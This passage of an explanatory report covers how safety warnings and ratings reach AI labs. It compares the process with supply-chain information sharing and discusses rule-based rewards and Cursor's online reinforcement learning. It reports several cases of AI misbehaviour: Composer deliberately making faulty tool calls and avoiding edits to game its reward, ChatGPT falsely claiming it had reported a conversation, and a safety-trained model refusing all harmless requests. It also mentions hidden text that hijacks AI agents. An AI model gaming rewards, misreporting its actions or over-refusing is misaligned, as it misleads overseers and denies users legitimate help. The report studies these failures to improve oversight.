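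Some staff may not speak up at all. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers surveyed said they had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in a meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Of those asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted. A marketing agency ran the survey, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Three former OpenAI employees say the company fired them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

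SB 53 gives some employees a better route. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report, and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter. Tech Policy Press notes that officers and directors accused of wrongdoing in a report are left out of the quarterly update about it. Employees who warn of a danger that breaks no law are protected only if the risk is catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that encourages individual users' delusions would probably not qualify, even if it harmed hundreds of people separately.

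### Outside researchers

In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a reward programme for outsiders who find safety flaws. Its bug bounty teams sort the reports, but the announcement gives no response time. The programme accepts attacks that hijack an AI agent through hidden text only if they work at least half the time. This makes reports easier to check, but it excludes rare failures that could still do a lot of damage. If 100,000 agents read a web page whose hidden text hijacks 5% of them, 5,000 are hijacked. OpenAI promises to try to acknowledge reports under its separate policy on software vulnerabilities, but that policy excludes problems with a model's behaviour.

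*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and consulted 49 experts. Many researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes, or didn't know which one to use. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, but most had no field for details about the model beyond its name, such as its version or whether the reporter had used it through the website or another company's app. There was little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw, so a researcher who wanted to warn five companies might have to fill in five forms.

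The researchers' own system sends one report to several organisations. It requires only six fields and begins with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The system directs anyone who answers yes to the last question elsewhere, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had already found, but nobody has yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

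The table below summarises what is public. It describes OpenAI except where it mentions California.

| Source of the warning | Who receives it | Can it stop a release? | Does the reporter hear back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users and classifiers | Trained reviewers, then investigators | No published step for this | Banned users can appeal; nothing published for people who report |
| Raters | Not public | Not public | Not public |
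| Internal testers | Those who decide on the launch | Yes, under the policy since May 2025 | Not public |
| Red teams | Those who run safety evaluations | Yes, if a blocking test covers the failure | Not public |
| Employees who use California's channel | The company; its directors see reports quarterly | Not automatically | Monthly updates |
| Outside researchers | Bug bounty teams | No published step for this | OpenAI aims to acknowledge software flaws; no stated time for safety flaws |

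### A procedure for urgent reports

A lab could fix many of these faults with a separate path for urgent reports. The levels and deadlines below are suggestions, and no lab is known to use exactly this scheme.

| Level | Example | Deadline for a decision | What the recipient can do | Reply to the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate danger | A user describes an attack planned for tonight | 1 hour | Call the police or emergency services | Same day |
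| Severe | The chatbot recommends a dangerous dose for a child | 24 hours | Add a filter, hold a release or restore an earlier model | Within 2 days |
| Serious | Long conversations seem to worsen users' delusions | 7 days | Start an investigation | Within 10 days, then monthly |
| Ordinary | The chatbot is rude | None | Pass it to the usual feedback path | Automatic receipt |

1. The rater presses a button on the rating screen, chooses a level and writes a sentence about what could happen. The guideline gives examples for each level, since people often fail to report harm that they don't recognise as reportable.
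2. The software sends the report to the lab and the vendor at the same time. The vendor can add a comment but can't delay or withdraw the report. Its contract forbids it to punish honest reports and requires it to pay raters for the time they take.
3. A named person on duty at the lab receives the report. This person has a deputy and doesn't answer to anyone responsible for the release date.
4. Lowering a report's level requires a written reason and a second person's agreement. If the deadline passes, the report goes automatically to a senior executive outside the product team.
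5. The rater gets a case number, then a message with the decision and a way to challenge it.

Testers and outside researchers can use the same form. Most reports would miss the 24-hour deadline if they were sent with a weekly delivery of ratings, so urgent ones need a separate channel. SB 53 sets similar time limits. According to METR, an AI evaluation organisation, developers have 24 hours to tell the state about incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and 15 days for other critical incidents. But those limits start when the developer discovers the incident, so they don't show how long a vendor held a report before passing it on.

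The reply to a safety report should come from the reporting system, because a chatbot can make one up. Winsome Marketing, a marketing blog, quotes a *Fortune* story in which ChatGPT insisted to a user that it had reported their conversation. OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT had not done so.

A lab can test the procedure by planting reports. If it plants 60 and all of them reach the right person on time, it can be 95% confident that the procedure loses or delays fewer than 5% of such reports.

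### False alarms, privacy and reviewers' time

Because harmful conversations are so rare, even an accurate detector mostly raises false alarms. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of harmful conversations and only 2% of harmless ones. In a test set that is half harmful, 98% of its flags are correct. But it would flag 80 harmful conversations and about 20,000 harmless ones in the million conversations from before, so only 0.4% of its flags would be correct. Reading all the flagged conversations at five minutes each would take nearly 1,700 hours. Sheahan found that newer models were better at both finding real problems and avoiding false alarms. But the test contained more bad behaviour than ordinary conversations do, so a larger share of flags would probably be false in everyday use.

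Sorting flags by severity can save most of this work. Suppose a stricter classifier flags five harmful conversations and 1,000 harmless ones. Reviewers who read a random 1% of the flags would finish in less than an hour but find only 0.05 harmful conversations on average. If a severity score puts four of the five among the top 100, reviewers can find those four in about eight hours.

People also learn to ignore alarms when there are too many. In a 2006 review of research on computerised prescribing, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. A lab should track how many urgent reports turn out to be justified, and give raters better examples if the share gets too low. It shouldn't punish individual false alarms, since this would also discourage real warnings. A single report also shouldn't be able to stop a release indefinitely. A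 one-day hold while a second person checks the case would limit the delay from a false alarm.

AI judges can help with the volume, but they miss harm that leaves users happy. Sheahan's method looks for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. These were about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules. In one case, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common sign of a romance scam. The judge found it only because the user also seemed distressed, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". It might have missed a scammer who was content, or a user who enjoyed having their delusions confirmed.

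The search covered only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. This protects privacy, but the method can't find harm to people who opted out. Reports from raters can also compromise privacy, because a worried rater may pass on more of a conversation than the recipient needs. The form could send only the relevant messages at first and let an investigator request the rest, with a record of who opened it. Telling the police is a far greater intrusion, and a mistake could badly harm someone who was only writing a violent novel.

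Aviation has a reporting system that protects reporters but still lets analysts ask them questions. Pilots, controllers and others can report safety problems to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates them. At least two analysts screen each report within three working days and can call the reporter for details. NASA then removes the reporter's identity and returns the slip that contained it as a receipt. The regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations if the person reported them within ten days. Labs could give raters similar protection by having an independent organisation receive their reports, though urgent cases would need a faster route.

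## Sharing information along the chain

An urgent safety report can go to the lab and the vendor at the same time. For ordinary ratings, a lab could similarly ask for the raters' original records as well as the vendor's summary. In a supply chain, information sharing usually means that a shop lets distant suppliers see its sales or stock as well as its orders. Researchers have used models, company records and laboratory games to find out how much this helps.

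### Three stages with and without shared sales

Chen and colleagues extend their model of a shop that averages recent sales to a chain with several stages. Suppose a shop buys from a wholesaler, the wholesaler buys from a factory, and the factory buys materials. Each has a lead time L of 2 weeks and forecasts demand by averaging the last p = 5 weeks. If only the shop sees what customers buy, the other two have to average the orders they receive. The variance of the factory's orders, q₃, relative to that of customer demand, D, is then at least:

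Var(q₃) / Var(D) ≥ (1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²)³ = 2.12³ ≈ 9.5

If the shop shares its sales, all three forecast from the same figures. The amplification no longer multiplies from stage to stage, and it depends only on the total lead time, 3L:

Var(q₃) / Var(D) = 1 + 2(3L)/p + 2(3L)²/p² = 1 + 2.4 + 2.88 ≈ 6.3

For example, customers normally buy 100 packs a week but one week happen to buy 120. The shop's five-week average rises by 4, so it raises its target stock by 8 and orders 128. Without sharing, the wholesaler sees 28 extra packs, reacts the same way and orders about 139, and the factory then orders about 155. With sharing, the wholesaler and the factory know that customers bought only 20 extra packs, so each adds 8 to the order it receives. The wholesaler then orders 136 and the factory 144.

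Sharing doesn't eliminate the swings, because every stage still reacts to a chance rise in sales. Shorter lead times make each reaction smaller:

| What the wholesaler and factory see | Lead time of 2 weeks per stage | Lead time of 1 week per stage |
|---|---|---|
| Orders only | At least 9.5 | At least 3.2 |
| Orders and customers' purchases | 6.3 | 2.9 |

Halving the lead times reduces the swings more than sharing does, and sharing adds little once lead times are short. The figures for orders only are lower bounds, which ignore that a shop's orders in different weeks are related. Applying the same ordering rule week by week gives exact ratios of about 13.5 and 3.8. Sharing therefore helps more than the bounds suggest, but still less than halving the lead times.

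The model assumes that average demand never changes and that each week's sales are independent of the others. It also assumes that every stage uses the same forecasting method, keeps no safety stock and can return surplus goods for free. Like the single-stage formula, the calculation is at most a rough guide to a lab's orders for rating work and doesn't apply to the preferences that the ratings express.

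### Why sharing may add little

Cachon and Fisher (2000), in *Supply Chain Inventory Management and the Value of Shared Information*, estimated how much sharing information reduces a supply chain's costs. In their model, one supplier serves several identical retailers whose average demand is stable. Using the retailers' data on demand and stock reduced the chain's costs by 2.2% on average and by 12.1% at most. The best possible use of the data would have saved at most 3.4% on average. Cutting lead times nearly in half saved 21%, and halving batch sizes saved 22%.

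Sharing sales data can add little because orders already contain information about sales. In an earlier example, half of any change in demand carried over to the next week, and a shop whose sales rose from 100 to 120 ordered 130. A supplier who knows the shop's ordering rule and its previous week's sales can calculate this week's sales from the order: (130 + 0.5 × 100) / 1.5 = 120.

Researchers disagree about how much a manufacturer benefits from seeing a retailer's sales. Lee, So and Tang (2000) calculated that the benefit is significant if demand in one period is related to demand in the next. A reply, *Information Sharing in a Supply Chain*, argues that it is insignificant if the manufacturer makes full use of the retailer's past orders and both companies know how demand behaves. *Reduction of the value of information sharing as demand becomes strongly auto-correlated* (Babai, Boylan and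 colleagues, 2015) also disputes a well-known claim that the percentage saving in stock keeps growing as the relationship between demand in successive periods gets stronger.

### Evidence from companies

Working backwards from orders fails if the shop doesn't follow its rule exactly. If a planner at the shop orders 15 extra packs for a local festival, the order is 145, and the supplier calculates that customers bought 130 packs when they bought 120.

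In *Information Sharing in Supply Chains*, Cui, Allon and colleagues (2015) think such departures explain why sharing helps more in practice than in theory. A large maker of drinks and snacks asked them how much retailers' sales data would improve its forecasts, and they analysed two and a half years of weekly records for 14 products. Standard theory predicted no benefit for ten of the products, but adding the sales data reduced the mean squared forecast error by 7.1% to 81.1%. The company considered a 10% improvement important and a 30% improvement very significant.

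Knowing how the retailer decided what to order improved the company's forecasts about as much as knowing what the retailer sold. The instructions raters follow are a fairly direct counterpart in human feedback. A lab that gets more ratings but doesn't know those instructions lacks one of the two kinds of information that helped the company.

In *Is there a benefit to sharing market sales information?* (2007), Hosoda, Naim and colleagues studied three soft drinks that a manufacturer sold to a large British grocery chain. The chain kept the drinks' prices steady, but the variance of its orders was still 1.9 to 2.9 times that of its sales. Sharing till data reduced the typical forecast error by 8–19%, or 15–34% in mean squared error, although theory again predicted no benefit.

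Both studies calculated how much better a supplier's forecasts could have been. Neither followed a company that started using the data, so they don't show that sharing it made orders steadier or saved money. Cui and colleagues mention a consortium of more than 30 trading partners that reported 5–20% lower inventory costs after it began planning, forecasting and restocking jointly. That result reflects closer cooperation as well as shared data.

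### What people do with shared data

Croson and Donohue tested sharing stock information in a second version of their beer game. In 11 teams of four students, everyone saw a chart of every player's stock, updated each week. In another 11 teams, each player saw only their own stock. With the chart, the variance of orders was 51.5% lower for distributors and 37.2% lower for factories, the two roles furthest from the customer, but only 8.5% lower for wholesalers and 5.6% lower for retailers.

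All but two of the 44 players who saw the chart still made the main mistake of giving too little weight to beer that was already on its way. Distributors and factories probably did better because they could see a customer's stock running low and prepare for a large order. Croson and Donohue suspect that telling the factory about the retailer's stock matters more than telling the retailer about the factory's.

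*Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"* (Katok and Hyndman, 2023) reports mixed results from games with 484 students at two American universities. A few players placed such extreme orders that the averages were useless, so the medians are a better guide. With the chart, the median variance of orders was 14% lower at the University of Texas at Dallas and 36% lower at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Only the difference at Wisconsin was statistically significant (p = 0.048, compared with 0.221 in Texas). Even this may overstate the evidence, because the test treats players as independent although teammates react to each other's orders.

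Sharing sales data instead of stock data has also produced mixed results. An earlier experiment, *Impact of point of sale data sharing on supply chain management* (Croson and Donohue, 2003), found that it steadied the orders of players far from the customer, even though every player already knew how demand behaved. *Supply chain decision making* (Steckel, Gupta and Banerji, 2004) found that faster ordering and delivery helped, but that shared sales data didn't always help.

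The experiment closest to a rating vendor's situation may be Anderson and Morrice's, on a mortgage service. According to Croson and Donohue, it found that sharing customers' orders can reduce costs and improve how the chain manages its capacity.

### Forecasts that people half believe

Unlike a sales record, a forecast describes something that hasn't happened yet, and the person making it may gain from exaggerating. Özer, Zheng and Chen (2011) studied this in a game between a manufacturer and a supplier. The manufacturer has a good idea of customer demand and sends the supplier a forecast. The supplier then pays for capacity. Since the manufacturer pays nothing for capacity it doesn't use, it has a reason to report high demand every time. In theory, its forecasts are therefore worthless and the supplier should ignore them.

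People behaved more honestly and trustingly than this. *Replication Report for "Trust in Forecast Information Sharing"* (Leider and Keppler, 2023) describes a replication with 90 people at two universities, using the version of the game in which the original effect had been smallest. Partners changed at random every round, so nobody could build a reputation. When a manufacturer privately expected 100 more units of demand, its report rose by 72 to 75 units on average. When a report rose by 100 units, suppliers added 59 to 61 units of capacity.

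Multiplying these figures shows that only about 44% of a real difference in demand reached the supplier's capacity. A supplier who knew what the manufacturer knew would have adjusted fully. The signal weakened because the manufacturer was only partly honest and the supplier only partly trusted the report, though there was more honesty and trust than theory predicted.

Distrust can build up in real business relationships. *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (2005) found that suppliers gave worse service to buyers whose forecasts were unreliable, and buyers gave inflated forecasts to suppliers with a history of poor service. A lab and a vendor could easily get into the same cycle. If the lab says it will need 200 doctors and uses 80, the vendor may reserve fewer next time. The lab may then ask for 300 to make sure it gets 200.

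A lab can make its forecast more believable by paying for part of it in advance. For example, a lab that expects to need 200 doctors could commit to 140 and describe the other 60 as uncertain. A vendor's claims about quality also need support. A claim such as "Our raters are 95% accurate" is hard to check, but the lab can give raters test items whose answers the vendor doesn't know and compare their ratings with the correct answers.

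Forecasts must also arrive early enough for suppliers to act on them. Bray and Mendelson point out that sharing is therefore better at reducing swings that companies can foresee well in advance. For sudden changes, they suggest fixing orders ahead of time, since a company can often commit to next quarter's orders but not next year's.

A lab may know months ahead that it will launch a model in Korean or revise its medical guideline. It should tell the vendor as soon as it knows, because recruiting and training raters takes time. The lab can't give much notice when users suddenly start complaining that the model flatters them. In that case, it could keep the month's rating hours fixed and change only which answers the raters judge.

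### What a vendor should pass on

No public study appears to have measured what a lab gains from seeing a vendor's full records. The suggestions below combine the supply-chain evidence with what is known about ratings.

| Record | What the lab can learn from it | Problem | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every individual rating, including rejected work | How divided raters are, and whether reviewers remove one side more often | Some rejected work is careless or AI-written | Mark rejected ratings and give the reason |
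| Disagreements, before anyone settles them | Which prompts or rules people read differently | Vendors may fear that disagreement looks like poor quality | Don't tie payment to agreement |
| Written reasons | How the rater understood the request | Reasons can repeat users' private details | Refer to numbered messages instead of quoting them |
| Guideline version | Whether preferences changed or only the instructions did | Vendors may add their own instructions | Give those version numbers too |
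| Time taken | Which tasks raters rush | Raters can leave a page open | Use it to find problems, not to set pay |
| Anonymous rater number | How many people produced the data, and whether their standards drift | Records may still identify someone | Use a new number for each client and restrict access |

Individual ratings are especially important because a summary can amplify a preference. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the warmer answer in every pair. If the vendor gets five ratings for each pair and passes on only the majority verdict, about 68% of its verdicts will favor the warmer answer. With 11 ratings per pair, the figure rises to 75%. The individual ratings would still show the original 60%. A majority vote is useful when a question has one right answer, but it exaggerates a difference in taste, and adding raters makes this worse.

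The lab needs the rater numbers to tell how much evidence it has. Suppose it buys 1,000 judgments, and the errors in any two judgments by the same person have a correlation of 0.05. The data are equivalent to about 690 independent judgments if 100 people made ten each, but to only about 170 if ten people made 100 each.

The guideline version also keeps the lab from mistaking a change in instructions for a change in raters' preferences. If more raters suddenly prefer warm answers, the lab can see whether they had just received a new instruction to reward warmth. It could then ask some of them to judge the same answers under the old guideline.

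Written reasons are useful mainly for finding misunderstandings. In the earlier cover letter example, a rater who wrote "The rewrite makes the letter much stronger" would have misread a request to correct typos. But Wu's experiment showed that a convincing reason doesn't mean the rating is correct.

### Users' privacy and rival clients

Raters may see a user's name, employer and health problems in a single conversation. The lab already has the conversation, so the main extra risk comes from copies the vendor keeps and from private details that raters repeat when explaining their ratings. Software can remove names and addresses before rating begins, but a letter about an unusual job may still identify its writer. The lab could leave such conversations out or have its own staff judge them. It should also set a deadline for the vendor to delete its copies.

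Raters need privacy too. If only two people on a project speak Icelandic, replacing their names with numbers does little to hide who they are. The vendor can avoid sharing the list that links numbers to names, and the lab can group small languages together when it analyses working times. Raters should know which records the lab receives and what it uses them for.

Secrecy is harder to maintain when a vendor serves several labs. A guideline can reveal what a lab thinks is wrong with its model, and a sudden request for biology experts can reveal what it plans to train next. The lab's contract could bar people who manage its project from working on a rival's. This restriction may be practical for managers but harder to apply to specialist raters, who are scarce. Giving each rater a different number for each client at least stops labs from comparing records to find out who else a rater works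 for. Secrecy may also be at risk if a rival invests in the vendor, as Meta did in Scale AI.

Sharing information with raters can also change their answers. Suppose 70% of raters honestly prefer answer A and the rest prefer B. If everyone answers honestly, a rater will agree with another randomly chosen rater 58% of the time on average (0.7² + 0.3²). If the lab rewards agreement and raters can guess which answer is more popular, a rater can raise this to 70% by always choosing A while the others answer honestly. If every rater does this, the lab sees unanimous support for A and doesn't learn that 30% preferred B.

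A published minimum time has a similar problem. If raters know that the software flags answers given in under 30 seconds, a careless rater can wait 30 seconds before answering. The lab should tell raters that it records time and disagreement but keep the exact thresholds private. It should also avoid basing pay on either measure and check quality with hidden test items instead.

### A question line

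Raters often have questions that their manager can't answer, such as whether a user who writes "Can you fix this?" wants corrections or a rewrite. If the vendor guesses, that guess may become the rule for thousands of ratings. A direct line for questions would let raters ask the person responsible for the guideline instead.

A rater could press a button next to the task, write a question and do other work until the answer arrives. The question would include the task number and guideline version, and would go to the lab and the vendor at the same time. The lab could aim to reply within one working day. It should send each answer to everyone who works under that guideline, since answering only one team can lead teams to apply it differently. Urgent safety reports should still go through their own channel.

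The number of questions can be manageable. If 1,000 raters each ask one question a week and 80% of the questions repeat earlier ones, the lab has 200 new questions to answer each week. At ten minutes each, that takes about 33 hours, roughly one person's working week. The vendor can match repeated questions to existing answers, but the lab should check a sample of those matches. Raters also need to be paid for the time they spend asking questions, because otherwise they have a reason to guess.

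Keeping the client secret need not prevent any of this. A question line can hide the lab's name from raters and the raters' names from the lab. Raters mostly need to know what their judgments are for and whose standards to apply, not which company is paying. Some questions will reveal the client anyway, for example if a chatbot names itself in its answer, so the lab shouldn't rely on complete secrecy.

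A quick answer from the lab can also do harm. If the lab tells all raters that "fix" means "improve the writing", they will agree more often, but they may all be wrong about what the user wanted. When the lab doesn't know what the user wanted either, it should tell raters to mark the request as unclear. When it wants to know what raters themselves prefer, it should explain the task without hinting at which answer is better.

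### Shared calibration examples

The lab, the vendor's reviewers and the raters can check whether they understand a guideline the same way by judging the same examples before seeing each other's answers. Thirty comparisons would be enough to begin a discussion. If the reviewers and the lab disagree about an example, the guideline is probably unclear, and correcting the raters won't help.

Each example should come with an explanation, which can include the answer the lab wants if the question is one of company policy. If the question is one of taste, the explanation should show how people's answers were divided, so that raters don't mistake the majority's preference for a rule. Some of the most useful examples will be conversations in which the user later made their wishes clear, such as by writing "no, just the typos". Raters could judge the answers before seeing that message, which would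 then show them when they had misunderstood the user. The lab should use only conversations from users who have agreed to this, or write new ones that pose the same problem.

Raters will soon remember these examples, so good results on them don't prove that raters understand the guideline. The lab needs a second, hidden set for testing, which it should replace regularly in case the answers spread. The lab should also send new examples to the people who prepare the training data, who may otherwise keep using the old meaning of a rule after raters have switched to the new one.

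### Testing whether sharing helps

A lab can test the effect of fuller records without changing the raters' work. It can train two kinds of reward model on the same ratings, one using majority verdicts and the other using individual ratings, giving less weight to repeated judgments by the same person. As in the trace test, it should train several copies of each. The better method is the one whose models' scores come closer to the users' verdicts on pairs left out of training.

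The question line and calibration examples need a different test, because they change how raters judge. The lab could assign teams to two groups at random:

1. Teams in both groups get the same guideline, pay and mix of tasks for eight weeks. Those in the shared group also get the question line and the calibration examples.
2. The lab hides the same kinds of trace-test pairs in everyone's work, to see how often raters agree with users.
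3. The groups use separate chat channels, and no team changes group partway through, since raters can't forget what they have learned.
4. In week five, the lab introduces a new rule to both groups and records how many days each team takes to apply it consistently.

Assigning whole teams to each group is better than assigning individual raters, because teammates talk to each other. With 20 teams of ten in each group and ten test pairs per rater, each group provides 2,000 judgments. If the correlation between judgments within a team is 0.01, a sample of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 60% to 66% in how often raters agree with users. A stronger correlation would require more teams.

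The main measure should be how well ratings agree with users, because steady ratings can be misleading. In the model in *Order Volatility and Supply Chain Costs* (Chen and Samroengraja, 2004), retailers that took turns ordering often gave a factory much steadier orders than retailers that ordered fixed batches when stock ran low, but in many cases the chain's total costs were higher. Similarly, a question line might make ratings very steady by teaching everyone the lab's own misunderstanding. The lab should also count the time and money spent on answering questions, including the time raters spend asking them.

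In Cachon and Fisher's model, shorter lead times and smaller batches saved more than sharing information did, so a third group could be worth adding. Its teams would get neither the question line nor the examples, but they would send the lab their ratings daily instead of weekly, letting it correct misunderstandings sooner. If these teams learned the new rule almost as quickly as the shared group and agreed with users just as often, daily deliveries might be enough.

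## Removing layers between users and training teams

Fuller records and daily deliveries leave every layer of a feedback path in place, but a lab can also remove layers. It can employ raters itself instead of going through a vendor, have a model apply written rules instead of asking raters, or train directly on what users do. Each change removes a handover where feedback can be delayed or distorted. But layers also catch problems, such as careless ratings or users' approval of bad advice, so a lab that removes one needs another way to catch them.

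### Employing raters directly

The safest way to bring rating in-house is to move one kind of question at a time. A lab might start with whether answers follow its safety policy, and hire raters to work on that alongside the people who write the guideline. For the first month or so, the vendor's raters should judge the same comparisons, so the lab can investigate any disagreements between the two groups before it trains on the new ratings.

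If a lab employs raters directly, it no longer has to book them weeks ahead. A rater who doesn't know whether "fix" means "correct" or "rewrite" can ask a colleague, and the guideline never leaves the company. As employees, raters may also gain protection under SB 53 if they report a danger.

In-house rating works best when raters are supposed to think like the designers. OpenAI says the internal experts who try out its models are experienced designers who have absorbed its Model Spec. Some of them had doubts about the flattering GPT-4o update.

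This closeness is a drawback when a lab wants to know what the public thinks. Coyne compares giving raters real authority to governments setting up agencies that make decisions independently. That independence is hard to keep if the raters' manager wrote the guideline. A vendor can also reach people in many countries whom the lab would never hire.

Coding tools are a partial exception, because a software company's staff are also typical users. Each month GitHub trains dozens of candidate versions of a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, and engineers at GitHub and Microsoft use them in their daily work. These engineers judge answers to their own requests, so nobody has to guess what the user meant.

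Vendors also help when the amount of work varies. Suppose a lab needs 4,000 hours of rating in the month before a launch and 1,000 in each of the next two months. If it employs enough people for the busiest month, it pays for 12,000 hours and uses 6,000. If it employs enough for a quiet month and buys the other 3,000 hours from a vendor, it pays only for the hours it uses. Anthropic already uses both internal teams and vendors. Most labs should probably employ raters for steady or confidential work that applies company policy, and use vendors for peaks, rare expertise and questions about the public.

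### Letting a model apply written rules

Experienced raters can't make up for a gap in their instructions. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at OpenAI whose raters had labelled similar safety prompts for several months. The first model trained on their work refused every harmless request in the test.

The raters had understood OpenAI's instructions, which asked them to collect varied answers to each prompt but didn't specify how often these should include an unnecessary refusal. Only a third of the harmless prompts had one, so the data contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. The safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training data, but this was enough to teach the model that refusing was nearly always fine. In another case, raters preferred answers about self-harm that gave an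 American suicide hotline number, which wouldn't have helped users elsewhere.

OpenAI's alternative was to have a model apply the rules during training:

1. People decide which requests the chatbot should refuse and what a good refusal looks like.
2. Researchers split this policy into simple statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response contains judgmental language", and decide which combinations are best.
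3. A second language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true of an answer.
4. Researchers label a small set of answers by hand, 518 in this case, and reword the grader's questions until it mostly agrees with them.
5. A program chooses how much weight each statement gets, using several computer-written answers of known quality to each prompt.
6. Reinforcement learning adds the result to the ordinary reward model's score.

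The total reward for an answer is:

total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Most of the φs (phi) are the grader's probabilities, and the *w*s are the weights. The program looks for weights that put each better answer at least one point ahead of each worse one. Suppose the reward model gives a judgmental refusal 1.2 and a polite one 1.0. The grader's probability of judgmental language is 90% for the first and 5% for the second, and the weight on that probability is −2. The totals are then −0.6 and 0.9, so the polite refusal scores 1.5 points higher.

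For comparison, OpenAI corrected the faulty human data by adding an unnecessary refusal to every harmless prompt, and trained a second model on it. Researchers then judged answers from three models without knowing which was which:

| What the model learned from | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests it didn't refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness ratings and human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
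| Helpfulness ratings and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues prefer the rules because they give the best balance between unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals, but their measure treats the two errors as equally bad. The model trained on human ratings was safer. On 790 unsafe prompts from public conversations, three automatic tools found disallowed content in 4.0–4.8% of answers from the model trained on rules and 0.2–1.2% of answers from the one trained on human ratings. A lab might reasonably accept more unnecessary refusals in exchange for less advice on committing crimes.

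The biggest practical gain is speed, because a corrected rule applies immediately to every answer the model writes in training, while a corrected guideline may require new ratings. The rules also avoid the imbalance that spoiled the first model, because the grader penalises each unnecessary refusal when it occurs.

### What the grader gets wrong

When a lab moves from raters to rules, people still write the policy, decide which faults matter most, label the examples that test the grader, and rate qualities such as helpfulness that are hard to reduce to rules. But the lab loses the chance that one of hundreds of raters will notice a problem nobody wrote a rule for.

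The grader adds its own errors. The largest one that Mu and colleagues tested, about the size of GPT-4, judged 93.6% of statements correctly. Three smaller ones scored 74.8%, 68.1% and 43.8%, the last of which is worse than chance. When an answer has to pass three statements, even the largest grader would judge all three correctly only 82% of the time if its errors were independent. Newer graders are probably more accurate, but long sets of rules made even recent models too lenient in tests by Liao and colleagues. Some model judges also did not detect that someone had swapped their preferences.

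A grader's errors also tend to go the same way each time, so training can exploit them. In the OpenAI experiment, smaller graders produced models that refused more harmless requests. The lab therefore needs a different judge for its final tests, preferably a person. Rising scores aren't enough to show that a model has improved. Wu found that a reward model trained with half its labels reversed still gave higher scores as it chose from more answers, although the chosen answers were no better than random ones.

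*Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) describes a program that selects rules for each case from a large pool, uses them to decide which of two answers is safer, and trains a reward model on the results. In January 2025, this model had the highest safety score on the RewardBench leaderboard, ahead of more than 160 others, many of them much larger. Unlike OpenAI's method, this method places a reward model between the rules and the training, so an unbalanced set of examples could again distort the rules.

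A rubric goes further and lists criteria for a single prompt. For the cover letter, it might give three points for correcting every typo, three for leaving the other sentences alone and one for pointing out a clumsy phrase. Katya's first project for Mercor, writing criteria for ideal answers, looks like this kind of work. If the rubric's writer thinks "fix" means "rewrite", the grader will reward rewriting every time. Rubrics can therefore remove careless variation between raters but not a shared misunderstanding.

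Rules work well for requirements that a company has the right to set and a grader can check, such as the form of a refusal. They are a poor substitute for raters when the lab wants to find out what people like, because the people who write the rules have to decide that in advance.

### New coding models every few hours

Training on user signals can remove the vendor, the raters and the guideline together. The best-documented examples come from Cursor, a coding tool since renamed Grok Build. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts with one key or ignores. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how they trained the model on these decisions, when it was handling more than 400 million requests a day.

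They illustrate the reward with a simple example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Making a suggestion is therefore worthwhile only if the programmer is more than 25% likely to accept it. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and other details.

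This kind of training works properly only with users' decisions about the current model's suggestions, so Cursor released each updated version to users and collected new data within 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the main gain was fewer interruptions. For example, if users had accepted 250 of every 1,000 suggestions before, they would now accept about 253 of 790, and the number of unwanted suggestions would fall from 750 to 537.

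Cursor later used a similar method for Composer, a model that writes and edits code on request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a full cycle takes about five hours. Each cycle collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from use of the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release. In an A/B test, the model's edits were 2.3% more likely to remain in users' code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are modest, but they may grow quickly because the cycle can run several times a day.

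Composer also learned to exploit the way Cursor calculated its rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples containing a faulty call to a tool, such as one that reads files. Composer began to make faulty calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. If success scores 1, failure scores −1 and the model has a 30% chance of success, an attempt scores −0.4 on average, while a faulty call avoids any penalty because the example is discarded. Cursor fixed this by counting faulty calls as failures.

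Composer also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Asking is often the right thing to do, so no single question looked suspicious. Cursor noticed the pattern because it was monitoring how often the model edited code, and it then changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use, because users with real work to do will complain. This seems right for a coding assistant that stops editing, but the argument depends on users being able to tell that something is wrong.

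### Hearts and corrections

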